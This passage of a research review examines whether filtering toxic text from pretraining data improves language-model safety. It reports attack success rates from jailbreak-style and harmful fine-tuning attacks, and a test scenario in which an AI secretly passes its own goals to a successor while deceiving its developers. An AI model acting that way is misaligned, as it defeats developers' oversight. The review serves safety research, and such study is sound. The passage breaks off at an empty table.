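Li and colleagues also ran an automated attack on the models with 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 10% model. With strong steering, those rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. They take this as a sign that toxic pretraining can make a model more robust.

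Steering clearly helped both models, but the difference between them could be chance. The rates correspond to 92 and 77 successful attacks out of 200. If the two models were really equally vulnerable, the best estimate of their shared rate would be 169 out of 400, or 42.25%. The gap measured in standard errors is then

$$z=\frac{0.46-0.385}{\sqrt{0.4225\times 0.5775\times\left(\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{200}\right)}}\approx 1.52,$$

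which gives a $p$-value of about 0.13. In other words, two equally vulnerable models would show a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in the clean model's favour to 17 points in the other model's favour. With the same success rates, the researchers would have needed about 330 requests per model to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. A comparison request by request might be more sensitive, but they report only the totals.

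Even a real difference would be hard to interpret, because strong steering had damaged the 10% model more. Its loss was 3.23 (a perplexity of about 25), against 2.88 (about 18) for the clean model. Both had started with a perplexity near 14. A model that struggles to write coherent text will also struggle to write a usable answer to a harmful request. A better test would have attacked the 10% model at medium steering, where its loss was close to that of the strongly steered clean model.

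### Is this a "definitive answer"?

Li and colleagues showed that a less toxic base model can become a more toxic finished model. The gaps after steering and DPO are too large to come from the choice of prompts, because with 3,000 prompts a model's average score on a scale of 0 to 100 has a standard error of less than 1 point. But the result may depend on several unusual features of the experiment, so their claim to give a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic data is too strong.

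The most obvious limitation of the 4chan experiment is the small amount of training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a later one-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI trained on 4 trillion tokens, over 150 times as many as the experiment's largest mixture. Groeneveld and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of the original OLMo on about 21 billion tokens before the learning rate reached its full value. The models in the 4chan experiment had finished, or nearly finished, pretraining after that many tokens.

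Longer training could make toxic data less useful. Merullo and colleagues found that a model's representation of a fact depends on how many times the relevant terms have appeared together in its training data. If toxicity works the same way, a long enough run on clean data might supply all the examples a model needs. Suppose one token in 1,000 of a clean dataset comes from toxic text that the filter missed. Training on 4 trillion tokens would then include 4 billion toxic ones, more than the roughly 2.2 billion tokens of 4chan in the 10% mixture. In the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues studied, however, a feature's representation depended on how common it was relative to other features. If that is also true of toxicity in language models, more training on the same clean data wouldn't help. The answer matters a great deal to developers of large models, but we can't get it from an experiment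 with models of one size.

A larger model might also handle toxic text differently, as it seems to with low-quality text. Mohri and colleagues cite the 4chan result as counterintuitive, but they did not test it.

The experiment is also limited because adding 4chan posts to C4 differs from leaving a web crawl unfiltered. In a normal crawl, toxic text is spread over news comments, novels, blogs and song lyrics, and a filter deletes much harmless text along with it. A model may learn to separate toxic text from other text more easily when nearly all the toxic text comes from one forum with its own style. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence for adding a concentrated source of toxic text than for switching off a filter.

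The models with 4chan data also trained on more tokens. At a 10% share, the total was about 22.3 billion, 11% more than for the clean model. Li and colleagues removed this difference when they tested MMLU, but they report no toxicity scores for models with equal token counts. They also did not train a model on C4 plus an equal amount of harmless text, though Trhlik and colleagues included a similar control in their study of much smaller models. The extra 11% of training is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap after weak steering, especially since the 10% base model had a slightly higher loss than the clean one. It could more easily explain the 2-point gap after SFT.

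All the toxicity scores come from Perspective, and no human readers checked them. This matters most for the strongly steered models, because Perspective measures rudeness, not whether a text makes sense. A ToxiGen score of 2.63 may be low partly because the text is too garbled to be insulting. Weak steering and DPO raised the loss much less, so this objection applies less to their results. Once Jigsaw shuts Perspective down, anyone who repeats the experiment will need human raters or another classifier. If the result held up, that would be more convincing than getting the same scores from Perspective again.

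Steering is also an unusual way to produce a finished model. Castillo and colleagues note that developers typically align models through instruction tuning and training on human or AI preferences. They also cite the AxBench comparison, in which steering vectors did poorly compared with simple prompting and fine-tuning. Li and colleagues steered base models and did not combine steering with SFT or DPO, so their largest gains apply to a kind of model that few people use. For ordinary post-training, the case for including 4chan posts rests mainly on DPO scores from one general-purpose preference dataset.

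As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the study or a critique devoted to it. The closest is a short discussion in *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), who found that filtering out text related to biological weapons worked well. They don't dispute the toxicity result, but they propose that it applies only to tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which a model can show without precise knowledge, and not to scientific facts that appear in only a few documents.

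O'Brien and colleagues also say the 4chan study found that filtered models were less robust to some attacks after safety fine-tuning. That overstates what the adversarial test showed. The models in that test had been steered rather than fine-tuned, and the gap between them could easily be due to chance.

A replication would take little compute by the standards of the field. All twelve pretraining runs took at most about 2,300 processor-hours, and repeating only the clean and 10% models would take a third of that. Adding a DPO run with pairs of toxic and harmless text would show whether the clean model still falls behind when post-training directly targets toxicity.

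## Do experiments on other harms and larger models agree?

Experiments on other harms and larger models only partly support the findings of Li and colleagues. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that a model pretrained only on the safest text later complied with slightly more harmful requests than one pretrained on unfiltered text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found that filtering out text about AI systems improved their finished model's behavior, but a model trained on extra examples of misbehaving AI behaved even better. Neither group measured toxic language, and nobody appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment on a model with more than about one billion parameters.

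### Training only on the safest text

Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. Two classifiers scored each web page from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and the page received the higher score. Slurs, threats and hate speech get a 4 or 5, but a page can get a 1 for the word "damn" or a mention of alcohol, and a 2 for briefly mentioning politics or religion. The combined score was also above 0 for some harmless pages. Keeping only pages that score 0 therefore removes much more than a normal toxicity filter does.

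The researchers then gave every model the same SFT, which mixed ordinary conversations with examples of refusing harmful requests. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to see whether this would weaken its safety training. They measured ASR with harmful requests from four public benchmarks.

Before the training on mathematics, ASR was near zero both for a model pretrained on raw data and for one pretrained with all the group's safety measures. The differences appeared afterwards. The table also includes models for which the researchers added other material to the safest pages, one kind at a time.

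| Pretraining data | ASR after mathematics | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Also rewritten unsafe pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Also refusals | 25.1% | – |
| Also moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Also warning tags | about 8% | – |

Only the comparison between the model trained on raw data and the one trained on pages scoring 0 tests whether filtering backfires, and the filtered model's attack success rate (ASR) was 5 points higher. This is surprising because filtering should help most when a model is later fine-tuned, yet the filtered model lost more of its safety training than the unfiltered one.

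The rise is small, however. If the requests are independent, a gap of this size would need about 740 requests per model to be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The four benchmarks may well contain that many. But another pretraining run on the same data could also give a different result, and Maini and colleagues do not report running one.

### Missing exposure or missing variety?

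Maini and colleagues' filtered model may have done worse because a short stage of SFT can't make up for what it missed in pretraining. They suggest that it had never seen unsafe patterns and so hadn't learned how to respond to them, which is a little too strong because its safety tuning included many harmful requests. Longpre and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on labelled examples failed to restore a filtered model's ability to spot toxic statements.

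The filtered data may also have been less varied, because the rule removed text about alcohol, romance and politics. A model trained on less varied data might learn everything less robustly, including refusals. Maini and colleagues could have tested this by deleting an equal number of random pages, but they report no such control.

Their benchmark scores count somewhat against this explanation. The filtered model's average across nine benchmarks was only 0.1 points lower than the unfiltered model's, though most of those benchmarks test science, mathematics and common sense, which the filter probably affected least. TriviaQA is more relevant because it tests general knowledge, and there too the scores barely differed, at 34.6% for the filtered model and 35.2% for the unfiltered one.

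A later study by an overlapping group, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), points the other way. The researchers trained models of the same size, mainly to find out when to add safety data. The model trained only on safe text scored 6.0% on TriviaQA, while one that also saw rewritten unsafe pages from the start scored 12.7%, so strict filtering may reduce a model's factual knowledge. Before any post-training, the safe-only model was also the least safe of the models under ordinary text generation. But all the others had received safety data, so this result shows that the safety data helped, not that filtering hurt.

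The experiment with rewritten pages doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. Maini and colleagues used a language model to turn pages with scores of 1 to 3 into textbook chapters, podcasts or conversations that explained why a subject was sensitive. In one example, a caption for a postcard of a lynching became a conversation between a parent and a child about racism. Adding such pages brought ASR below that of the model trained on raw data. But the pages simultaneously exposed the model to harmful subjects, made its data more varied and added many explicit warnings. A model trained on the original pages with scores of 0 to 3 would have been more informative, because its data would have included ordinary adult subjects without the worst abuse.

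If exposure does explain the improvement, it is exposure to the subject rather than to abusive wording, which the rewritten pages leave out. Li and colleagues got their result with the original 4chan posts. The two experiments therefore agree that a model needs training data about harmful subjects, but not that the data must be in its original form.

An outside test makes the 5-point rise look less dependable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned this project's raw-data and filtered models on 3,900 examples of complying with harmful requests. The filtered versions resisted this slightly better on average, though not consistently, and were particularly vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of harmful answers. The tests differ because O'Brien and colleagues trained the models to misbehave, while Maini and colleagues taught them mathematics. Together, the tests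 are good evidence that strict filtering gives little protection against later training, but only weak evidence that it makes a model worse.

### Refusals and warning tags

The largest improvements came from adding safety lessons to the pretraining data. For pages scoring 4 or 5, Maini and colleagues generated conversations in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request. They then turned these conversations into articles about the ethics of the behaviour, which they call moral education. Together, the conversations and articles lowered ASR from 33.6% to 20.0%. This shows that good examples help when they are included in pretraining, but it is not evidence for keeping toxic text, because the model only saw what a language model had written about the toxic pages.

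The warning tags come closer to what Li and colleagues propose, because they require the developer to keep the unsafe text. Whenever a page counts as unsafe, the developer inserts a special marker meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions, about one for every 20 tokens. Safe pages never contain the marker. The model learns to predict the marker as it would any other token, so it comes to expect it in unsafe text. If it learned this perfectly, then after any text $x$,

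$$p(\text{tag}\mid x)\approx 0.05\times P(\text{unsafe}\mid x).$$

Multiplying the tag's probability by 20 would then give the probability the model assigns to the page being unsafe. A model trained on both C4 and 4chan also has to distinguish between the two kinds of text, but the distinction is hidden in its activations, whereas tags let a developer read it from the model's output.

Maini and colleagues use this estimate in a method called Safe Beam Search. Ordinary beam search keeps several unfinished answers at once, extends each with its most likely next tokens, and keeps the most probable results. Safe Beam Search adds a check:

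1. Extend each unfinished answer with several possible next tokens.
2. For each extended answer, compute the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, keep the answers that the model considers most probable, and repeat.

Suppose someone asks for malware, and one candidate answer begins with working code while another begins with a refusal. If the tag has a probability of 0.04 after the code and 0.005 after the refusal, the model's estimated probability that the text is unsafe is 80% for the code and 10% for the refusal. The search would probably discard the code, even if the model gave it a higher probability as an answer. But the method only compares candidates, so if all of them are harmful, it still keeps half.

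Tags and Safe Beam Search together reduced ASR to about 8% after the mathematics fine-tuning. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tags only during SFT, ASR was about 30%, so the model had to learn them in pretraining. Inserting tags at 5% of positions worked better than at 3% or 10%.

This is a good example of co-design, because the method needs both a model that has learned the tags and a search that looks for them. A developer who had deleted all the unsafe pages would have nothing to tag. But the experiment doesn't show that unsafe text helps without tags, whereas Li and colleagues claim that toxic text does.

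### Text about misbehaving AI

Tice and colleagues studied text about AI systems instead of toxic language. A model told "You are an AI assistant" may behave like the AI systems in its training data, many of which are villains such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. If so, training on warnings about dangerous AI could help make a model dangerous, which Tice and colleagues call self-fulfilling misalignment.

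The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents, a stage called midtraining. For one model, they deleted every document that matched a list of keywords. A document matched if it contained a term such as "large language model" or combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents and nearly all discussion of AI, good or bad. They repeated other documents to fill the gap, so the filtered model got as much training as the other models.

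Two other models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their data. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations, and the other's showed them behaving well. The documents were written as research papers, news articles, lectures, stories and film summaries.

To test the models, Tice and colleagues had another AI model write 4,174 questions with two possible answers each. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly pass on its own goals. The table gives the percentage of bad choices on the 2,671 questions whose scenarios also appeared in the synthetic documents. The finished models had been through SFT and DPO.

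| Pretraining data | Base model | Finished model | Finished model, asked to be harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
| AI text filtered out | 30.9 | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67.2 | 46.8 | 42.3 |
| Bad examples in the last billion tokens | 73.5 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 |

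For the first two columns, the prompt told the model only that it was an AI. For the last column, the prompt told the model to be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

Filtering helped here, both before and after post-training. After post-training, the model pretrained without AI text made bad choices about 10 percentage points less often than the unfiltered one. Good examples helped far more, and filtering added little once a model had them. After post-training, a model with both made bad choices 10.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% for a model with good examples alone.

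### Why did bad examples lead to better behaviour?

The model that saw bad examples throughout pretraining was worse than both the unfiltered and filtered models before post-training, but better than both afterwards. Tice and colleagues, citing Li and colleagues, suggest that post-training may target bad behaviour more easily when the model has seen a lot of it early on.

The figures fit the inequality for when filtering backfires. Post-training made the filtered model 0.5 points worse. It improved the unfiltered model by 3.7 points, far less than the 13.8-point gap between the two base models, so the filtered model still did better. It improved the model with bad examples by 24 points, enough to overcome a gap of 19.9 points. Post-training therefore helped more when the pretraining data contained more bad behaviour, but ordinary web text contained too little to make filtering backfire.

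In the 4chan experiment, DPO similarly helped the 4chan model far more than the clean one. In both cases, the post-training data didn't target the behaviour being measured. Tice and colleagues' safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking by an AI.

But part of the improvement may have come before post-training. Tice and colleagues tested the model whose training data included bad examples during midtraining, before SFT or DPO. Its rate of bad choices fell substantially within the first 8.4 billion tokens, although the share of bad examples in its data had not changed. They have no explanation for this. Midtraining also introduced multiple-choice questions, so the model may have just been learning how to take the test.

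The unfiltered model is also an imperfect baseline. Tice and colleagues reused a model that O'Brien and colleagues had pretrained for *Deep Ignorance*, and it had the strongest tendency to choose whichever answer came first. Each question appeared with its answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score 50%. If a model answers a share $b$ of the questions by position and makes bad choices on a share $m$ of the others, its score is

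$$\frac{b}{2}+(1-b)\,m.$$

A model that picks the first answer 60% of the time could be answering a fifth of the questions by position. With $m$ at 26.8%, that would raise its score by about 5 points, which would explain about a third of the 14-point difference between the finished unfiltered model and the one with bad examples. Position bias matters less for the comparison with the filtered model, because Tice and colleagues trained both models in that comparison and found little such bias in either.

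However, the gap in that comparison is less than 5 points, and Tice and colleagues trained only one model on each dataset. Their margins of error, between 0.7 and 1.4 points for these two models, reflect eight variations in the wording and order of the questions, so they don't measure how much the result would change with another random seed. A full training run cost about $35,000, which explains why there were no repeats.

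Multiple-choice tests also show only which option a model picks from a list, not what it would do during a long task. On the 1,503 questions with no matching documents, the finished models ranked in the same order: the model trained with good examples did best, followed by those trained with bad examples throughout, with filtered text, and with unfiltered text. But the same AI model wrote both sets of questions, and they cover similar risks, so this is a limited test of whether the effect generalises.

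Results on a personality test were less favourable to filtering. The filtered base model chose more answers that indicated manipulativeness, narcissism or psychopathy than the unfiltered one did. Tice and colleagues think it had not learned well how an AI should behave, so its answers were closer to random. Post-training removed most of these differences, so they matter mainly to people who use the base model.

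### When bad examples do lasting harm

When Tice and colleagues added bad examples only late in training, either in midtraining or in a final billion tokens, the model made bad choices about 47% of the time after post-training, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model. Asking the model to be harmless hardly helped. This is the study's clearest evidence that post-training can fail to remove a bad influence from earlier training.

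The model that saw bad examples throughout also saw more of them, about 5.5 billion tokens compared with about 0.5 billion for the others. A small amount may teach a model to misbehave, while a larger amount also teaches it to tell good behaviour from bad. Alternatively, what a model learns last before post-training may influence it most. Adding 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples near the end would show which explanation is right, but nobody seems to have tried it.

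Other evidence also suggests that the end of pretraining matters. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models that received the same SFT and DPO but differed in the final 500 million tokens of pretraining. Models that ended on safety text lost less of their tendency to refuse harmful requests than those that ended on ordinary web text. On one set of harmful requests, the measured loss of this tendency averaged 35.7 with safety text and 51.2 with web text over three seeds. For toxic language, these results suggest caution about adding 4chan posts just before post-training. Li and colleagues mixed them in from the start, so their experiment doesn't show whether late exposure would work as well.

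Tice and colleagues' models responded to further training differently from those of Maini and colleagues. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on about 730 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions, and the rates of bad choices stayed roughly where post-training had left them. The share $s$ of the improvement that later training undid, as used in the earlier inequality, was therefore close to zero. But when they fine-tuned the models on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining dataset gave consistent protection.

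### Toxic language in larger models

Most experiments that train larger models on toxic language fine-tune existing models. *DATE-LM* (2025) compares fine-tuning on harmless data with fine-tuning on the same kind of data plus a small share of unsafe examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, the unsafe examples raised the attack success rate from 32.0% to 40.7% on ToxicChat, a set of toxic user messages, and from 62% to 86% on another test. Two one-billion-parameter models also got worse. These results confirm that bad data does harm when no safety training follows, which Li and colleagues accept. They can't show whether the same data would have made later safety training more effective.

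*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) deals with toxic language more directly. The researchers fine-tuned a base model with 7 billion parameters on 24,000 persuasive but toxic Reddit replies, adding an instruction to be mean or harassing to the training prompts. Four of the five instructions they tried made the model less harassing than their comparison method did. So even a fairly large model can learn from toxic text without becoming as toxic as its examples, if something in the prompt explains the toxicity. Li and colleagues gave their models no such instruction, though 4chan's distinctive style may have served a similar purpose.

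Other work is evidence against training on toxic text in the usual way. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates how much each token in the training data contributes to a model's toxicity, then changes the training objective to suppress the influence of the worst ones. The method works in both pretraining and fine-tuning. It reduced toxicity by up to 10 times compared with an untreated model, and by up to 3 times compared with methods such as DPO. Both figures are best cases, and the second compares early suppression with later detoxification. Testing co-design would require applying DPO to both the suppressed and the untreated model, then comparing their toxicity.

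### Does the kind of unwanted data matter?

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that harmful pretraining data sometimes improves a model's safety and sometimes reduces it. The effect may depend partly on the kind of data. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, expect filtering to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as rudeness.

The results from Tice and colleagues don't fit this division well. Choosing to deceive a developer is a tendency, yet filtering reduced it, and the advantage remained after post-training. One possible reason is that a list of keywords can find and remove most text about AI, and a model can learn little from the rest about how an AI assistant behaves. Toxicity is harder to remove because insults, threats and contempt appear in novels, news reports and ordinary arguments.

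*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also suggests that the effect of post-training may depend on how the pretraining data was filtered. The researchers removed medical text from pretraining, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and then trained the models to refuse medical questions. Refusal training worked better than on an unfiltered model when they had removed individual medical tokens, but worse when they had removed whole documents.

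They explain that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject missing from its training data by telling unfamiliar words from familiar ones. That doesn't work for toxicity, because the words themselves remain in the filtered data. "Vermin" still appears in articles about pest control and the names of minorities in encyclopedias, but the two are rarely combined to insult people. To avoid such an insult, the model has to recognise what the combination means, and a toxicity filter removes the examples from which it could learn that.

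## Can toxic text be labelled, rewritten or timed instead of deleted?

Besides deleting toxic text or training on it like any other text, developers can label it, rewrite it, follow it with a comment, or choose when the model first sees it. In the experiments that compared labelling with filtering, labelling reduced toxicity more. But few researchers measured the effects of these methods after post-training, and most of the methods mark the text as bad, which nobody did in the 4chan experiment.

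The table shows how each method would treat an invented comment: "The mayor closed the library on Friday. Someone should burn his house down."

| Method | What the model reads in training |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Nothing |
| Conditional training | A "good" marker, the first sentence, a "bad" marker, the second sentence |
| MEDA | "toxicity: 0.5 The mayor closed the library on Friday. Someone should burn his house down." |
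| INST | "This is a toxic post. Post: The mayor closed the library on Friday. Someone should burn his house down." |
| Safety reflection | The whole comment, then "Unsafe: Violent" and a marker that ends the text |
| Rewriting | "The mayor closed the library on Friday. I'm furious with him." |

Only filtering and rewriting keep the threat itself from the model.

### Labelling every sentence

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, labelled their data one sentence at a time. A classifier named Detoxify estimated how likely each sentence was to be toxic. The researchers put a "good" marker before sentences below a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. For a document with sentences $x^1,\dots,x^n$ and markers $c^1,\dots,c^n$, training then maximises

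$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(x)=\log \pi_\theta(c^1,x^1,\dots,c^n,x^n),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole labelled text. This is the usual pretraining objective, so only the data changes. The model learns to continue a good marker with civil text and a bad marker with toxic text, and the developer starts every output with the good marker. Unlike the models trained on 4chan posts, it doesn't have to guess which kind of text it is reading.

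The researchers pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. The model with ordinary training wrote text with an average toxicity of 0.0141. Conditional training lowered this to 0.0011, about 13 times less, and filtering gave the second-lowest toxicity. To train the filtered model, they discarded the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the others to keep the amount of training the same. The filtered model was worse than the ordinary model at predicting the last word of a passage, while the model trained with labels was slightly better.

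Detoxify both labelled the training data and scored the output, which gave conditional training and filtering an advantage over ordinary training. The models also wrote these texts without a prompt, which is an easy test. In a harder test, another language model generated prompts over ten rounds to provoke offensive replies. Both methods worked well, and the model trained with labels was up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary one. But its toxicity was still rising after the tenth round.

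Labelling takes about as much compute as filtering, because both need a classifier to score the whole dataset. Korbak and colleagues note that Google's PaLM 2 developers got good results from labelling only a fraction of their data. The models that Korbak's team trained went through no general post-training, so we can't tell whether labelling would still outperform filtering after it.

### Labels in plain words

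In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested labels on larger models, with 357 million to 8.3 billion parameters. They cut their data into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one for toxicity with Perspective. One method, MEDA, put "toxicity: 0.5" before samples that scored at least 0.5 and "toxicity: 0.1" before those that scored below 0.1. The other, INST, used a sentence instead, such as "This is a non-toxic post. Post:". Samples with scores in between got no label. They also left some of the other samples unlabelled so that the model would learn to handle ordinary text.

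The filtering baseline removed the 4% of samples with a toxicity score of at least 0.5 and replaced them with non-toxic ones. Averaged over four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, filtering lowered toxicity probability by 17%, while the labelling methods MEDA and INST lowered it by 54% and 61%. In a model with 8.3 billion parameters, filtering lowered it by about 20% and INST by about 70%, so INST's advantage over filtering did not shrink in the larger model.

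However, these figures for MEDA and INST come from tests in which the researchers also put the non-toxic label before each prompt. Leaving it out reduced the gain from INST by 54 percentage points, to about 7%, which is less than filtering achieved. Labelled pretraining was therefore effective mainly when the label was also added to the prompt.

Filtering improved these models' detection of offensive text by 2.5%, and INST improved it by 1.3%, averaged over the four smaller models. Longpre and colleagues had found that filtering made detection worse. The filter here was mild, and the researchers replaced the text they removed. When they deleted 2.5% of documents from one model's data without replacing them, detection fell by 8%. That drop is suspiciously large for such a small deletion, and it comes from a single small model, but replacing deleted text seems an easy precaution.

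The format of the label also matters. In one model, MEDA with its two fixed scores lowered toxicity probability by 36%, while exact scores such as 0.67 lowered it by only 7%. Li and colleagues compared steering against MEDA and INST, but they describe MEDA as using the exact score and prompted the model with "toxicity: 0". Their comparison may therefore understate MEDA's effect.

A label in plain words is also easy to abuse, because anyone can put the toxic label before a prompt to get toxic text, as Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge. More recently, Castillo and colleagues sent the control signal through a channel separate from the text, so that users can't type it. Their signal can also change within a document. Prabhumoye and colleagues did not test their labels after post-training, which might teach a model to ignore them.

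### Teaching the model to check what it writes

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind the 4chan experiment, introduces Safety Reflection Pretraining, which puts safety labels after the text instead of before it. The method splits each document into segments of up to 100 words, mostly at the ends of sentences. A small classifier judges each segment "Safe" or "Unsafe", and the label is inserted right after the segment. Unsafe labels also include a category and a marker that ends the text.

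A model trained this way learns to assess what it has just written and to stop if it labels it "Unsafe". Reflections work with ordinary text generation, whereas the tags that Maini and colleagues used need a special search to be effective because they sit at random positions.

Li, Tang and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, then applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with ordinary and safety examples. They added reflections to the pretraining data, to the SFT answers, to both or to neither. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for the GCG attack on two sets of harmful requests, and for an attack that forces the model to begin its reply with the first 20 characters of a harmful answer.

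| Where the reflections appear | GCG, first set | GCG, second set | Forced beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 21.2% | 35.7% | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 22.4% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| SFT only | 4.9% | 7.4% | 17.7% |
| Both | 2.9% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

Reflections in pretraining alone did not help, probably because SFT then taught the model to answer without them. Reflections in SFT alone brought most of the improvement, and adding them to pretraining as well cut the remaining attack success rate by 41% to 79%. A developer who tested the pretraining change only with ordinary SFT would have seen no benefit. These figures are direct evidence that the value of pretraining data can depend on the post-training that follows.

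Pretraining on reflections also made the model better at recognising unsafe answers. It identified 91% of them, compared with 80% for the model that learned reflections only in SFT, but it also gave slightly more false alarms. General ability barely changed, with an average score of 46.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 47.6% without any reflections.

The ASR of the model with reflections stayed low after further fine-tuning only when the developer took two measures. The developer mixed about 30 of its own SFT examples into the new training data, and made the model with reflections start each answer with a reflection. Its ASR was then 0% after fine-tuning on school mathematics and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. In the same tests, the model without reflections and the one that Maini and colleagues had released both exceeded 75% after the harmful fine-tuning. Without the two measures,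 the model with reflections had an ASR of about 21% after the mathematics and 80% after the harmful answers. Someone who downloads the weights can skip both measures, so the method offers little protection to an open model.

One argument for using reflections rather than filtering alone is that a model can work out harmful answers from harmless text. Li, Tang and colleagues tested this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects, where the forbidden question was which drug to use to harm someone. They deleted every text that answered it directly. When they forced the start of its response, the model still answered correctly up to 31% of the time, because it could work backwards from what it knew about side effects. Deleting the side effects as well cut this to nearly zero, but lowered accuracy on permitted questions from 73% to 54%. Adding reflections to the dataset with only the direct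 answers removed lowered the rate of harmful answers to 8% without hurting accuracy on permitted questions.

This experiment concerns dangerous knowledge, which a model can sometimes deduce from other facts. But the same objection to filtering may apply to toxic text, because a model can build an insult from harmless words. The experiment also shows that a developer can combine filtering with reflections.

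The reflections require a classifier to judge every segment, and they add a few tokens per 100 words, both in training and whenever the model writes. Spacing them further apart uses fewer tokens but weakens the defence. In a model with 360 million parameters, placing them every 1,000 words instead of every 100 raised the attack success rate (ASR) for the forced beginning from 21% to 33%.

### Rewriting 4chan posts

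Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, rewrote text from the same 4chan collection that Li and colleagues used. They gave 100,000 post-and-reply pairs to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They told it to list any true facts in the messages, turn each fact into a question and answer, and then rewrite the messages inoffensively while keeping the facts and the colloquial tone.

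The average Perspective score fell from 0.19 to 0.13 after rewriting. Conversations that Gemini wrote from scratch scored 0.14, so the rewritten posts were about as civil as the model's own writing. The original score of 0.19 is surprisingly low, given how many posts in the full collection Perspective had rated as toxic. The researchers scored several categories, and the average probably includes rarer ones such as threats, so toxicity in the narrow sense may have fallen further.

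They fine-tuned a small Gemini model on the rewritten messages and tested it on 5,000 of the questions to see what knowledge survived. It answered 92% correctly, more than before the fine-tuning, so the rewritten text preserved many facts. But the questions cover only facts that Gemini identified when it rewrote the messages, so the test doesn't measure how many facts it missed.

The rewritten posts were also about as varied as the originals, whereas deleting toxic text can make a dataset less varied. Two random rewritten posts shared hardly more two-word phrases than two random originals did, while Gemini's invented conversations overlapped about three times as much.

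Rewriting takes the most computation of these methods. Jiang and colleagues estimate that in the worst case it takes about a third of the computation needed to train on the same data. A developer only has to rewrite the data once and can then reuse it, and a smaller rewriting model needs less computation. Rewriting only the most toxic 5% of a dataset would take about a twentieth as much computation as rewriting all of it, plus the computation needed to find that 5%.

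Jiang and colleagues did not pretrain a model on the rewritten posts, so they did not test whether such a model would be easier or harder to detoxify. Rewriting removes real abuse, which a model may need to form a clear toxicity direction. A good test would be to pretrain one model on C4 plus the original 4chan posts and another on C4 plus the rewritten versions, then apply the same DPO to both. The datasets would cover the same subjects in much the same style, so a difference between the models would probably come from the abuse.

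Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, measured how rewritten text affects a model's toxicity. They trained a small model on a collection of hate speech, then used another model to rewrite the collection. When the small model gave a word a high probability, they made the rewriting model less likely to use it. They generated several versions of each text and kept the one that best balanced civility with closeness to the original meaning.

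Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, on the rewritten text lowered its toxicity probability from 0.42 to 0.18. Shao and colleagues present this as cleaning data at the source, but GPT-2 XL had already learned from ordinary web pages, including toxic ones. Their experiment therefore shows that rewritten hate speech works well as post-training data, but it didn't test a model trained only on the rewritten version.

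### Early or late?

A developer who labels or rewrites toxic text must also decide when in training to use it. Korbak and colleagues trained some models in the ordinary way on the first 50% or 90% of their data and added labels only to the rest. Starting late was always worse. For leaks of personal information, the average score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the second half and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth, and toxicity followed the same pattern.

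They concluded that it is better to train a model well from the start than to have it unlearn bad behaviour later. The labelling experiment made a different comparison from the one by Li and colleagues, whose recommendation sounds like the opposite. All the models in the labelling experiment read toxic text, and they differed only in when labelling began.

Sam and colleagues found that adding safety data from the start of pretraining is not always best. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The safety data consisted of rewritten unsafe pages and examples of refusals, plus unsafe pages with warning tags in one set of runs. The researchers added this data from the beginning, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. Without it, the models trained only on safe text. The researchers tested each model after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included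 safety examples, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics. The table gives the starting point that led to the lowest attack success rate (ASR).

| Stage | Ordinary text generation | Safe Beam Search |
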